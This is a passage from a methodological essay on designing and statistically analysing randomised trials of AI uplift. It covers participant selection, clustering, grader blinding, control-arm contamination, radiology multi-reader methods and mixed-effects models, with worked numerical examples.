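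More developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Some didn't finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps. A bigger sample recruited in the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

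Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR is considering several changes. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit. Randomly assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder, since half the participants would have no AI. It would also reduce statistical power, as the formulas show, because differences in general ability between developers would again affect the comparison.

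Other methods have no control arm. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long 5,305 logged pieces of work by seven METR staff would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. In a questionnaire that METR (2026) published in May, respondents put the value of their work with AI at 2 times what it would otherwise be, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR has some doubts about numbers that large, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity, gave the lowest estimates. Both methods rely on guesses about what would have happened without AI, and the 2025 trial showed that such guesses can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

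Studies of dangerous capabilities avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the tasks. But people who use AI every day may still decline to join, or may drop out or try less hard if they are assigned to the control arm. All of these distort the comparison or narrow the population it covers. Researchers should at least record why people decline and report dropout separately for each arm.

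### Teams, sites and sessions

When participants submit work as a team, researchers should randomise teams and count each team as one unit, so n in the formulas becomes the number of teams. Huang and colleagues had 444 participants but only 148 teams, or about 30 for each of their five schedules. In the example with one arm each, grouping the 80 people into teams of four would leave ten teams per arm. If teams differed from each other as much as individuals do, the standard error would rise from 4.7 to about 7.9 points. Teams may well differ less than individuals, since strong and weak members partly balance each other out, but planners shouldn't assume this without data.

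Assigning AI access to individuals within a team does not recover the sample size lost by randomising whole teams, because teams exist to work together and the member with AI will share what it produces. More generally, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to match the unit of randomisation to the way participants can influence each other, and to randomise whole clusters if necessary.

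Sites and sessions work differently, because researchers can often put both arms in each. People who attend the same session share an instructor, a batch of reagents and perhaps an internet outage. The effects of these shared factors cancel when a session includes both arms, but not when the whole session gets one condition. Suppose the 80 people attend eight sessions of ten, four sessions per arm, and sessions differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. That adds 2 × 25 / 4 = 12.5 to the squared standard error, more than the differences between participants contribute, and raises the standard error from 4.7 to 5.9.

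Mixing the arms in a session makes it easier for participants to share what the AI told them. Putting the arms in separate rooms at the same site, as Active Site did, is a reasonable compromise. Any lasting difference between the rooms, such as in equipment or staff, will still look like an effect of AI unless the arms swap rooms partway through.

### Assigning graders

Differences in graders' severity cancel only if each grader marks the same share of each arm's work, without knowing which arm it came from. Otherwise the error can be large. Suppose graders differ in severity with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one marks all the AI arm's work and another marks all the control arm's, the gap in severity between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points. That is larger than the standard error from everything else in the example, and recruiting more participants doesn't reduce it.

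Every grader can score every answer, as the four expert raters did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which solves this problem and also shows how well the graders agree. When that is impractical, each grader can score an equal share of both arms' answers to each task. Splitting each participant's answers among several graders also helps, because a grader impressed by someone's first answer may score the next one generously, making that person's results look more correlated than they are.

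*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blinding graders by removing identifying data from the work, shuffling its order and using graders with no other role in the study. Shuffling matters because graders can become stricter or more lenient over time, and if they mark one arm first, that drift creates a difference in scores between the arms. The paper also recommends practice sessions and a minimum level of agreement among graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70.

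Even so, graders can often recognise text written with an AI's help. A grader will mark the AI arm down if they dislike the style, or up if they find it authoritative. This bias doesn't cancel when the arms are compared, because the grader's severity differs between them. Asking graders to guess which arm each piece of work came from at least shows how far the blinding failed.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Huang and colleagues also had ten language models judge the proposals. The models were consistent with each other and detected the benefit of AI access, but missed the harm from receiving it late, which the human experts had found. Because the models shared this error, their judgments are closer to evidence from one grader than from ten independent graders.

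### Keeping the arms apart

Spillover from AI users and contamination of the control arm can undo the benefits of a good allocation. Anyone in the control arm with a phone can use a chatbot. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later version of their interview study, quote an interviewee who expects more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug.

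If a fifth of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, the study will measure a true effect of 10 points as about 8. With fixed tasks, it then needs about 56% more participants to have the same power.

The interviewees proposed several remedies:

- monitoring AI use in the control arm and removing people who break the rules
- an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty
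- keeping the arms apart through staggered schedules or recruitment from scattered places
- restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network
- incentives for following the rules

Preventing cheating is better than removing cheaters, who may be the most ambitious or the most stuck participants. Removing them from one arm makes the two arms differ in more than AI access, so the main analysis should keep everyone in the arm they were assigned to, with an estimate for those who followed the rules as a check. An amnesty for participants who admit cheating helps with that second estimate. As Paskov and colleagues note, paying people for good results makes a study more realistic but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Longer and more natural studies also face more interference, so a clean comparison may require giving up some realism.

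Paskov and colleagues map the problems their interviewees raised to three kinds of validity: whether a study measures what it is intended to measure, whether AI access caused the difference, and whether the result generalises. They leave out a fourth, statistical conclusion validity, which covers power, precision and whether the analysis suits the data, because the interviewees' problems did not concern statistical estimation. But the map covers only the problems that 16 practitioners raised, and their studies may have had statistical problems too. A reviewer who used the map as a checklist could approve a study that treated five results from one person as results from five independent people.

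## Analysing the scores with methods from radiology

After a study, the analyst has to turn a grid of scores into an estimate of uplift, with an interval that suits the conclusion the researchers want to draw. Radiologists have had standard methods for this since the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires multi-reader multi-case studies before new imaging tests reach the market, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Most analysts of these studies use either the DBM method, which Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published in 1992, or the method Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995.

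A typical study has four to ten radiologists and 50 to 200 patients, judging by the ranges in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. Uplift trials often have many people and few tasks. The formulas still apply to these trials, but one approximation in them becomes unreliable.

### Ten numbers from 2,000 ratings

Radiologists seldom use accuracy as the score. Instead, a reader rates each case on a scale from "definitely no disease" to "definitely disease", and researchers calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

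An AUC is calculated from a whole set of ratings, so a single case doesn't have one. If five readers judge 200 cases with two imaging methods, they produce 2,000 ratings but only ten AUCs, one for each reader with each method. We can't tell from those ten AUCs alone how much the result depended on which 200 cases were in the study.

Chakraborty's *Chapter 16 DBM method background* describes how researchers tackled this in the early 1980s. They split the cases into subsets, for example 60 cases into three sets of 20, and measured how much the AUC varied between them. The estimate relied on very few values and depended on how they split the cases. To measure a reader's own inconsistency, they also had to have the reader read the cases again. In one of Chakraborty's early projects, the calculations produced negative variances, which are impossible.

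The analysis also has to allow for correlation between the conditions, since a set of hard cases lowers the scores in both.

### DBM and the jackknife

A hypothetical study illustrates the methods. Five judges each read 40 transcripts and decide whether the AI in each one misbehaved. They do this first without help, and again some weeks later with an AI assistant that points out suspicious passages.

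| Judge | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

DBM begins with the jackknife, a technique in which the analyst recalculates a score with one case left out, and repeats this for every case. With c cases in total, the pseudovalue for a case is:

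c × score − (c − 1) × score without that case

A case's pseudovalue measures how much that case contributed to the reader's score. Judge A got 28 of the 40 transcripts right with the assistant. If we remove one that A got right, A's score is 27 out of 39, so the transcript's pseudovalue is 40 × 28/40 − 39 × 27/39 = 28 − 27 = 1. If we remove one that A got wrong, the score is 28 out of 39, and the pseudovalue is 28 − 28 = 0. For accuracy, the pseudovalue is therefore the original mark of 0 or 1. The pseudovalue also equals the original mark for any other score that is a simple average over tasks, such as a mean mark out of 100, so in most uplift studies the jackknife step changes nothing.

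It does matter for AUC. Suppose 20 of the 40 transcripts contain misbehaviour and a judge's suspicion ratings have an AUC of 0.80. A bad transcript that the judge rated above all 20 harmless ones has a pseudovalue of 1.21, and one rated above only ten of them has a pseudovalue of 0.18. The analyst now has a pseudovalue for every combination of reader, case and condition, so the radiology example above has 2,000 values instead of ten.

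The next step is an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the pseudovalues among its possible sources:

pseudovalue = mean + condition + reader + case + condition-by-reader + condition-by-case + reader-by-case + condition-by-reader-by-case + error

The reader and case terms stand for general ability and difficulty, which cancel when everyone judges every case in both conditions. The condition-by-reader term is the variation between people in how much they gain, and the condition-by-case term is the task-specific effect variance. Analysts summarise each source by a mean square, written MS(T) for the condition (T for "test" or "treatment"), MS(TR) for condition-by-reader, MS(TC) for condition-by-case and MS(TRC) for the three-way term. The test statistic is:

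F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + max(MS(TC) − MS(TRC), 0)]

The denominator is the average value MS(T) would have if the condition made no difference. MS(TR) and MS(TC) both contain the leftover noise in single marks, so subtracting MS(TRC) stops the formula from counting it twice. An F well above 1 is evidence of an effect.

Statisticians have criticised DBM because it treats the pseudovalues as independent observations, though they all come from recalculating scores on one dataset. Chakraborty reports Hillis's view that the method works but lacks rigour. The criticism is weak for plain accuracy, because the pseudovalues are then the actual marks.

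### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Obuchowski and Rockette analyse the ten scores directly, as Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*:

score = mean + condition + reader + condition-by-reader + error

The error includes a reader's own inconsistency and the luck of which cases are in the study. Ordinary analysis of variance would assume that the errors in the ten scores are independent. Here they are correlated, because everyone judged the same cases, and the model has three covariances to describe this:

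- Cov1, between one reader's errors in the two conditions
- Cov2, between two readers' errors in the same condition
- Cov3, between two readers' errors in different conditions

If the 40 transcripts happen to be unusually hard, all ten scores fall together, which raises Cov2 and Cov3 equally and doesn't affect the comparison. But if the set happens to include many transcripts on which the assistant is good at spotting the problem, only the five aided scores rise together, which makes Cov2 larger than Cov3. The gap between them measures how much the study's result depends on the choice of transcripts. Twice the gap equals the task-specific effect variance divided by the number of tasks.

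An analyst can use the jackknife again to estimate the covariances. For each pair of judges, the analyst takes the covariance of their pseudovalues across the transcripts and divides it by the number of transcripts. Averaging these values over pairs in the same condition gives Cov2, and averaging over pairs in different conditions gives Cov3.

With r readers, the test statistic is:

F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

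The average scores in the example are 0.62 and 0.71, each 0.045 from the overall mean of 0.665. MS(T) is the number of judges times the sum of these squared distances, or 5 × 2 × 0.045² = 0.02025. The five gains differ from their average by 0.01, −0.04, −0.04, 0.01 and 0.06. Their squares add up to 0.0070, and MS(TR) is half of this sum divided by r − 1, or 0.0035 / 4 = 0.000875.

If the conclusion covers only these 40 transcripts, the covariance term drops out and F is 0.02025 / 0.000875 = 23.1. This is equivalent to a paired t-test on the five gains. If the transcripts are a sample from a larger population and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.0006, the denominator is 0.000875 + 5 × 0.0006 = 0.003875 and F falls to 5.2. A difference of 0.0006 means that the true benefit of the assistant varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With 20 transcripts, the same variation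 would double the difference to 0.0012.

| Transcripts | F | Degrees of freedom | P | 95% interval for the gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23.1 | 4 | 0.009 | 3.8 to 14.2 |
| Random, 40 of them | 5.2 | 78 | 0.025 | 1.2 to 16.8 |
| Random, 20 of them | 2.9 | 247 | 0.09 | −1.3 to 19.3 |

The scores are the same in all three rows, but with 20 transcripts a claim about AI transcripts in general would not reach significance.

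### Hillis's corrections

The degrees of freedom in the table measure how much information the denominator of F is based on. When there are few, the denominator is uncertain, so F has to be larger to be significant. For a comparison of two conditions, Obuchowski and Rockette originally used r − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 4 here, whether or not the cases were random. For the 40 random transcripts, that would give a P of 0.08 instead of 0.025.

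This made the test far too cautious. Chakraborty's online textbook describes, in *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, a simulation of 2,000 studies with no true effect. A 5% test should have given about 100 false positives, but the original method gave none. Hillis proposed different degrees of freedom, which for two conditions are:

(r − 1) × [denominator of F / MS(TR)]²

In the example this is 4 × (0.003875 / 0.000875)² = 78. With this change, the simulations gave false positives 5% of the time.

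Hillis also introduced the rule of replacing a negative value of Cov2 − Cov3 with zero, since a negative denominator would make no sense. The same problem arose in DBM, which used four versions of F, depending on which variance estimates were negative. DBM was also somewhat over-cautious, according to *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, and Hillis replaced the four versions with the single formula given above.

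After these corrections, the two methods are equivalent if the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis uses the jackknife to estimate its covariances. A widely used dataset, collected by Van Dyke and colleagues, shows how they correspond. Five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta in two kinds of MRI scan of the same 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other.

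| Quantity | Obuchowski-Rockette | The same × 114 | DBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS(T) | 0.00480 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| MS(TR) | 0.000551 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Allowance for cases | 5 × 0.000105 | 0.060 | 0.100 − 0.040 = 0.060 |

Every quantity in DBM equals its Obuchowski-Rockette counterpart multiplied by the number of cases, so the ratios are identical. Both methods give an F of 4.46, 15.3 degrees of freedom and a P of 0.052. The University of Iowa team that maintains much of the software recommends Obuchowski-Rockette in its *Software Background*, because that method models the scores themselves and its parameters are easier to interpret.

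Treating readers or cases as fixed rather than random also changes the result here. In *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, Smith and Hillis (2025) analyse the same data and get P = 0.019 with readers fixed and P = 0.042 with cases fixed. When both are treated as random, so that the result generalises to new readers and new patients, it is not significant.

### When each participant works in one arm

Most uplift trials give each participant AI access for every task or for none, so analysts can't compare the same person's scores with and without AI. Radiology studies have the same limitation when a separate group of readers interprets each type of scan. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* (2026), four radiologists read the mammograms and four others read the MRI scans of the same patients.

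Hillis and Schartz give the model for readers nested in conditions:

score = mean + condition + reader within condition + error

Cov1 disappears because no one works in both conditions. The formula for F follows from the model. With r participants per arm, the average score in one arm has variance

(reader variance + error variance − Cov2) / r + Cov2

and the averages of the two arms have covariance Cov3. The variance of the difference between them is therefore

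(2 / r) × (reader variance + error variance − Cov2) + 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3)

The expression in the first bracket is what an analyst measures by taking the variance of participants' scores within each arm and averaging the two. *Chapter 41 Split Plot Study Design* calls this MS[R(T)], for readers within treatments. Putting it in place of MS(TR) gives:

F = MS(T) / [MS[R(T)] + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

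The degrees of freedom are 2(r − 1) × [denominator of F / MS[R(T)]]².

If ten different judges had produced the scores in the example, five unaided and five aided, MS(T) would still be 0.02025. But MS[R(T)] would be 0.0025, almost three times the earlier MS(TR), because differences in general ability between judges would no longer cancel.

| Transcripts | P, same five judges in both conditions | P, two groups of five |
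|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Random, 40 of them | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Random, 20 of them | 0.09 | 0.13 |

With tasks fixed, the nested version is the ordinary two-sample t-test on one average per participant. This is the easiest correct analysis for a trial like Active Site's. The correlation between a person's results on the five tasks already affects how much the 153 averages vary, so the test doesn't need an assumed value for it, such as 0.4. The t-test leaves out only the variation of the effect between tasks, which the term with Cov2 − Cov3 adds.

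The arms often end up with different numbers of participants. The squared standard error is then the variance between participants in each arm divided by the number of participants in that arm, summed over the two arms, plus 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3). Hillis and Soh (2023) extended the method to unequal groups to compare 53 Australian radiologists with 15 from Singapore. The free R package RJafroc has a function for two conditions with unequal numbers of readers. The nested examples in Smith and Hillis's guide to MRMCaov, another free R package, have cases, rather than readers, nested in conditions, or cases nested in readers, so RJafroc is the more natural choice for a standard uplift trial.

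The model assumes that Cov2 is the same in both arms. This is doubtful when the participants in one arm all use the same AI, because shared errors make Cov2 larger among them. If the arms are of equal size, the assumption does not affect the comparison between them, because the variance of the difference depends only on the average of the two Cov2 values. The interval for a single arm's score should use that arm's own Cov2.

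### Choosing the score

Laboratory and hacking tasks usually produce a success rate or a mark, and the analyst can use each participant's average. When people judge whether something is harmful, the analyst can use accuracy, sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If 10% of transcripts are harmful, a judge who calls every transcript harmless is right 90% of the time. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that the judge passes, so reporting both separates missed harms from false alarms. An assistant that merely makes people more suspicious will raise sensitivity and lower specificity. AUC stays the same if the added suspicion raises all the ratings without changing their order.

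All four work with the Obuchowski-Rockette method. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a dental study, applies it to AUC, sensitivity and specificity. But sensitivity uses only the positive cases, so if half of the 40 transcripts in the example were bad, an analysis of sensitivity would have 20 cases to generalise from, and the last row of the tables above would apply.

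The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In Van Dyke's data, P is 0.052 for the AUC calculated directly from the ratings. Smith and Hillis get 0.13 when they first fit a smooth curve to each reader's ratings. They get 0.020 when they count a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as a positive diagnosis and compare sensitivity, which was 92% with one kind of scan and 82% with the other. A researcher who chose among these after seeing the results could report either a significant difference or none, so the protocol should name the outcome and any cut-off in advance.

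For an oversight study, I would usually make sensitivity at a fixed specificity the main outcome, or report the two together, because someone eventually has to decide which transcripts to escalate. AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half of all harmless transcripts. AUC is more useful when nobody yet knows what cut-off people would use.

### Gallas's method for right-or-wrong data

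Gallas and colleagues developed a third approach, which works directly from pairs of marks and needs neither pseudovalues nor bell-shaped random effects. Take the average accuracy of r judges on c transcripts in one condition. Its square is an average over all possible pairs of marks, and each pair is of one of four kinds. For marks of 0 and 1, the average product for each kind is the probability that both marks are right:

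- M1: a mark paired with itself
- M2: one judge, two transcripts
- M3: two judges, one transcript
- M4: two judges, two transcripts

Pairs of the last kind share nothing, so M4 is the square of the true accuracy. Counting how many pairs there are of each kind gives the variance of the average:

[M1 + (c − 1) × M2 + (r − 1) × M3 + (r − 1)(c − 1) × M4] / (rc) − M4

The analyst estimates each probability from the matching pairs in the data. Suppose five judges are each right 71% of the time, and any two of them are both right about the same transcript 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if their marks were independent. If all five mark the same 40 transcripts, the standard error of their average accuracy is 5.4 percentage points. Treating the 200 marks as independent would give 3.2 points.

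To compare conditions, the analyst does the same with pairs of marks from different conditions and combines the results. The method also works for AUC calculated directly from the ratings, because that is an average over pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, but it doesn't work for AUC from a fitted curve. On Van Dyke's data, the method gives a P value of 0.051, almost the same as the jackknife's 0.052. The FDA distributes free software for the method, iMRMC, which *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* used.

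For a complete grid of right-or-wrong marks, there is little reason to prefer one of these methods to another. *Multireader, Multicase Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* reanalysed three published datasets with five methods: DBM, Obuchowski-Rockette, Beiden-Wagner-Campbell, Song's and Ishwaran's. When readers were treated as fixed, the first four gave almost identical results. When readers were treated as random, the first three led to roughly the same conclusions, though Beiden-Wagner-Campbell tended to give wider intervals. Ishwaran's method sometimes gave significant results where the others did not, and a version of DBM with Song's modified jackknife sometimes gave different results from the original. Whether readers were treated as fixed or random, and whether the AUC came from a fitted curve, made important differences to the results. The true effects in these three datasets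 are unknown, so they can't establish which method has the right false-positive rate, but they suggest that those two choices matter more than which of the main methods an analyst uses.

### Too few tasks

Hillis's degrees of freedom allow for uncertainty in MS(TR) but treat Cov2 − Cov3 as if it were known exactly. This is reasonable in radiology because, as Hillis and Schartz note, studies typically have at least 50 cases, enough to estimate the covariances fairly precisely. In the table for the five judges, however, the degrees of freedom rose from 78 to 247 when the number of transcripts fell from 40 to 20. This is a warning sign, because a study with fewer transcripts should contain less information.

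An older formula by Satterthwaite, which DBM used before Hillis's correction, counts the uncertainty from cases too. For two conditions it is:

[MS(TR) + MS(TC) − MS(TRC)]² / [MS(TR)² / (r − 1) + MS(TC)² / (c − 1) + MS(TRC)² / ((r − 1)(c − 1))]

Satterthwaite's formula gives 14 degrees of freedom for Van Dyke's 114 patients and Hillis's gives 15, but the two differ greatly for the earlier invented example, in which six people attempted four tasks and gained 10 points on average. Hillis's formula gives 148 degrees of freedom, an interval from 1.3 to 18.7 points and a P value of 0.02. Satterthwaite's gives 4 degrees of freedom, the earlier interval from −2.0 to 22.0 points and a P value of 0.08. The wider interval is more credible because four tasks can't support 148 degrees of freedom for a claim about tasks in general. Anyone who uses radiology software to analyse an uplift trial with a handful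 of tasks should check which formula it uses.

The rule that replaces negative values with zero can also hide variation between tasks. In Active Site's trial, the effect varied between the five tasks by about as much as chance would produce, so the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 would be close to zero and might well be negative. If it were negative, the software would set it to zero and print the standard error for fixed tasks under a heading for random tasks. Even if the true effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the estimate would be zero or negative about a quarter of the time in a trial of that size with a correlation of 0.4 between each person's results.

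Hillis and Schartz advise treating readers as fixed when a study has fewer than four, and preferably having more than four before generalising to other readers. I would use a higher minimum for tasks, about ten, because tasks in an uplift study usually differ more from each other than radiologists do. With fewer tasks, it is safer to treat them as fixed or assume a value for the task variance than to estimate it.

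### Linked tasks and gaps in the grid

The jackknife leaves out one task at a time and assumes that the other results would have been the same without it. That assumption is wrong if participants must succeed at one task before they can attempt another. Active Site's participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so leaving out cell culture but keeping virus production gives data from a study that could not have taken place. The formulas would also count the two tasks as separate draws from a population of tasks, although anyone who failed at cell culture was bound to fail at virus production too.

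The simplest remedy is to merge linked tasks into one and score how far each person got. Active Site's five tasks would become four. A cyber exercise where participants must break into a network, gain administrator rights and then copy a file would count as one task with three stages, however many checkpoints the researchers recorded. Averaging over the resulting independent tasks then works as before, but there may be very few of them.

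Gaps in the grid are harmless if the researchers planned them, as in a split-plot design. MRMCaov can also handle data in which some readers lack ratings for some cases, if the analyst estimates the covariances with the jackknife or Gallas's method. A third option, DeLong's method, works only for complete grids and for AUC calculated directly from the ratings.

Gaps that participants create can bias the comparison between arms. If people in the control arm give up on the hardest tasks and the analyst leaves those cells empty, the control arm's average covers easier tasks than the AI arm's, and the software cannot detect this. Hong and colleagues scored unfinished tasks as failures, which keeps both arms on the same tasks but means the outcome reflects persistence as well as skill. Leaving the cells empty is better when tasks are missing for an outside reason such as a power cut. A study with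 many gaps should report the result under both rules.

These methods also don't protect against a narrow sample. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* warns that radiologists at one hospital tend to read images alike because they work closely together, so P values from a single hospital may be too small when the claim is about radiologists in general. Students recruited from one university may also be alike.

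These methods all use averages and differences in percentage points, which are poorly suited to tasks that hardly anyone completes. Only 13 of Active Site's 153 participants completed RNA quantification, so AI access could have raised the success rate on that task much more than it could have lowered it. Mixed-effects regression can instead model the odds of success on each task while adjusting for participants' experience.

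## Analysing the scores with mixed-effects models

When tasks are scored pass or fail, a mixed-effects model usually models the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. If AI access doubles the odds, a 25% chance becomes 40% and a 5% chance becomes 9.5%. The same effect can therefore apply to easy and hard tasks without predicting success rates below zero or above 100%, whereas a fixed effect in percentage points can predict such rates.

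### The terms of the model

The model uses the logarithm of the odds, so that effects add up instead of multiplying:

log-odds of success = intercept + AI effect + participant term + task term + task-specific AI effect

The intercept is the log-odds for a typical participant attempting a typical task without AI, and the AI effect is what AI access adds to the log-odds on a typical task. Both are fixed effects. The participant term is positive for participants who are abler than typical, and the task term is positive for tasks that are easier than typical. The task-specific AI effect is how much more or less AI helps on a particular task than on a typical one, and it applies only in the AI arm. These last three terms are random effects, which means their values are assumed to come from bell curves centred on zero, and the software estimates how wide the curves are. Statisticians call the participant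 and task terms random intercepts and the task-specific AI effect a random slope.

Suppose the intercept is −1.1, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success, and AI access adds 0.7 to the log-odds. An able participant (+1.0) attempts a hard task (−2.0) on which AI helps less than usual (−0.4). Without AI the log-odds are −2.1, or an 11% chance of success. With AI they are −1.8, or 14%.

| Term left out | What the analyst then assumes | Consequence |
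|---|---|---|
| Participant term | One person's results on different tasks are unrelated | The interval is too narrow if each person works in one arm |
| Task term | All tasks are equally hard | The odds ratio is closer to 1 than it is for a typical task |
| Task-specific AI effect | AI multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task | The interval is too narrow for a claim about tasks in general |

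If participants work in both arms, the model also needs a term that lets the effect of AI vary between participants. A trial with one arm per person can't estimate this term. To estimate it, participants must do at least two tasks in each arm. Barr (2013) points out in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that with only one result per person in each condition, the model can't separate real variation in the effect from random error.

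### The dispute over random slopes

Psycholinguists, whose experiments also cross people with items, have argued for years about whether to include every random slope that the design allows. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argued for including them all. They simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items, with half the items in each condition. When the condition made no difference on average, models without random slopes gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. The rate was higher with more items because the standard error shrank while the effect still varied between people. Models with all the slopes gave false positives about 6% of the time.

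Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, objected that the extra terms reduce power. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in both conditions, with an effect that was the same for every person and item. The model with all the slopes had 36.4% power, against 45.5% for the model with none, and its false-positive rate was 3% instead of the intended 5%. They recommend starting with the full model and removing terms as long as the fit doesn't get significantly worse, using a lenient significance threshold of 20%. In their simulations, this recovered power when the slopes were small, and false positives stayed close to the full model's worst rate.

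The two sets of simulations differ mainly in how much the effect varies. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, the variance of each slope was on average as large as the variance of the noise in a single response. In Matuschek and colleagues' simulations, it was never more than 16% as large. It is also uncertain how much power a model loses by including unnecessary slopes. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* simulated the family of models that includes the logistic one and found the loss of power "not that severe". Researchers still disagree about which slopes to include, as *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* notes in justifying its own choice.

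In an uplift study where each person works in one arm, the only random slope to decide on is the one that lets the effect of AI vary between tasks. Even small variation matters when many people attempt each task. Suppose AI makes no difference on average, but its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with a correlation of 0.4 between a person's results, an analysis that ignored this variation would produce a significant average effect about 17% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would do so about 8% of the time.

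The data won't reliably show whether the model needs the slope. In the same trial, a test at the lenient 20% level would miss a standard deviation of 5 points about four times in ten. The slope therefore belongs in the model whenever the conclusion covers new tasks, regardless of the test result, and the analyst can leave it out when the tasks are fixed.

### Three ratios for one effect

A mixed model's odds ratio applies to a given participant attempting a given task, so statisticians call it conditional. It's further from 1 than the population-average odds ratio, which compares the success rates of whole arms. In this invented example, half the participants are less able than the others, and AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 9.

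| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able half | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| More able half | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

Nothing has gone wrong in the last row. The odds for a mixed group are not the average of its members' odds, so the ratio shrinks even when the arms are perfectly balanced. It shrinks more when people differ more. As an approximation, the population-average log odds ratio is the conditional one divided by

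√(1 + 0.35 × variance of the participant and task terms)

If the random-effects variance is 4, a conditional odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a population-average odds ratio of about 1.6. Two studies of the same model can therefore have consistent results but report different odds ratios, if one reports the conditional ratio and the other the population-average ratio.

A third ratio, the risk ratio, divides one success rate by the other. In the example it is 70/30, or 2.3, and it is the only one of the three that means "2.3 times as many people succeeded". An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but exaggerates it when success is common.

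*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone. The largest increase it describes on any single benchmark was about fourfold, so the overall figure is probably an odds ratio. If it is, and the internet-only group answered 25% of questions correctly, the group with language models would have answered 58% correctly, or 2.3 times the internet-only group's accuracy.

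The conditional effect suits questions about a particular kind of person, such as how much AI would help a capable novice with a hard step. A government that wants to know how many more people could succeed needs the population average. An analyst can get both from one mixed model by predicting each participant's chance of passing each task with and without AI, then averaging each set of predictions and comparing the averages. Reporting the average success rates both with and without AI prevents most misreadings.

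### How the models fail

The software fits a mixed model by adjusting its values until the fit stops improving. Sometimes this process fails and the software prints a convergence warning. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), Bates, Kliegl and colleagues found that the usual cause is a model too complex for the data rather than a poor algorithm. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) counts 90 parameters in the full model for an experiment with three factors. The random part of the uplift model above has only four: the widths of the three bell curves and a correlation between a task's difficulty and how much AI helps with it. If the model needs simplifying, the correlation should be removed first, since models without such correlations performed almost as well as full models in simulations by Barr and colleagues.

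Researchers who have to remove more terms from a model disagree about which to remove first. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in many laboratories, started with the terms that mattered least in theory. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* started with item effects. An uplift study that started with task effects, the equivalent of item effects, would soon remove the task-specific AI effect, which is the term a general conclusion needs most.

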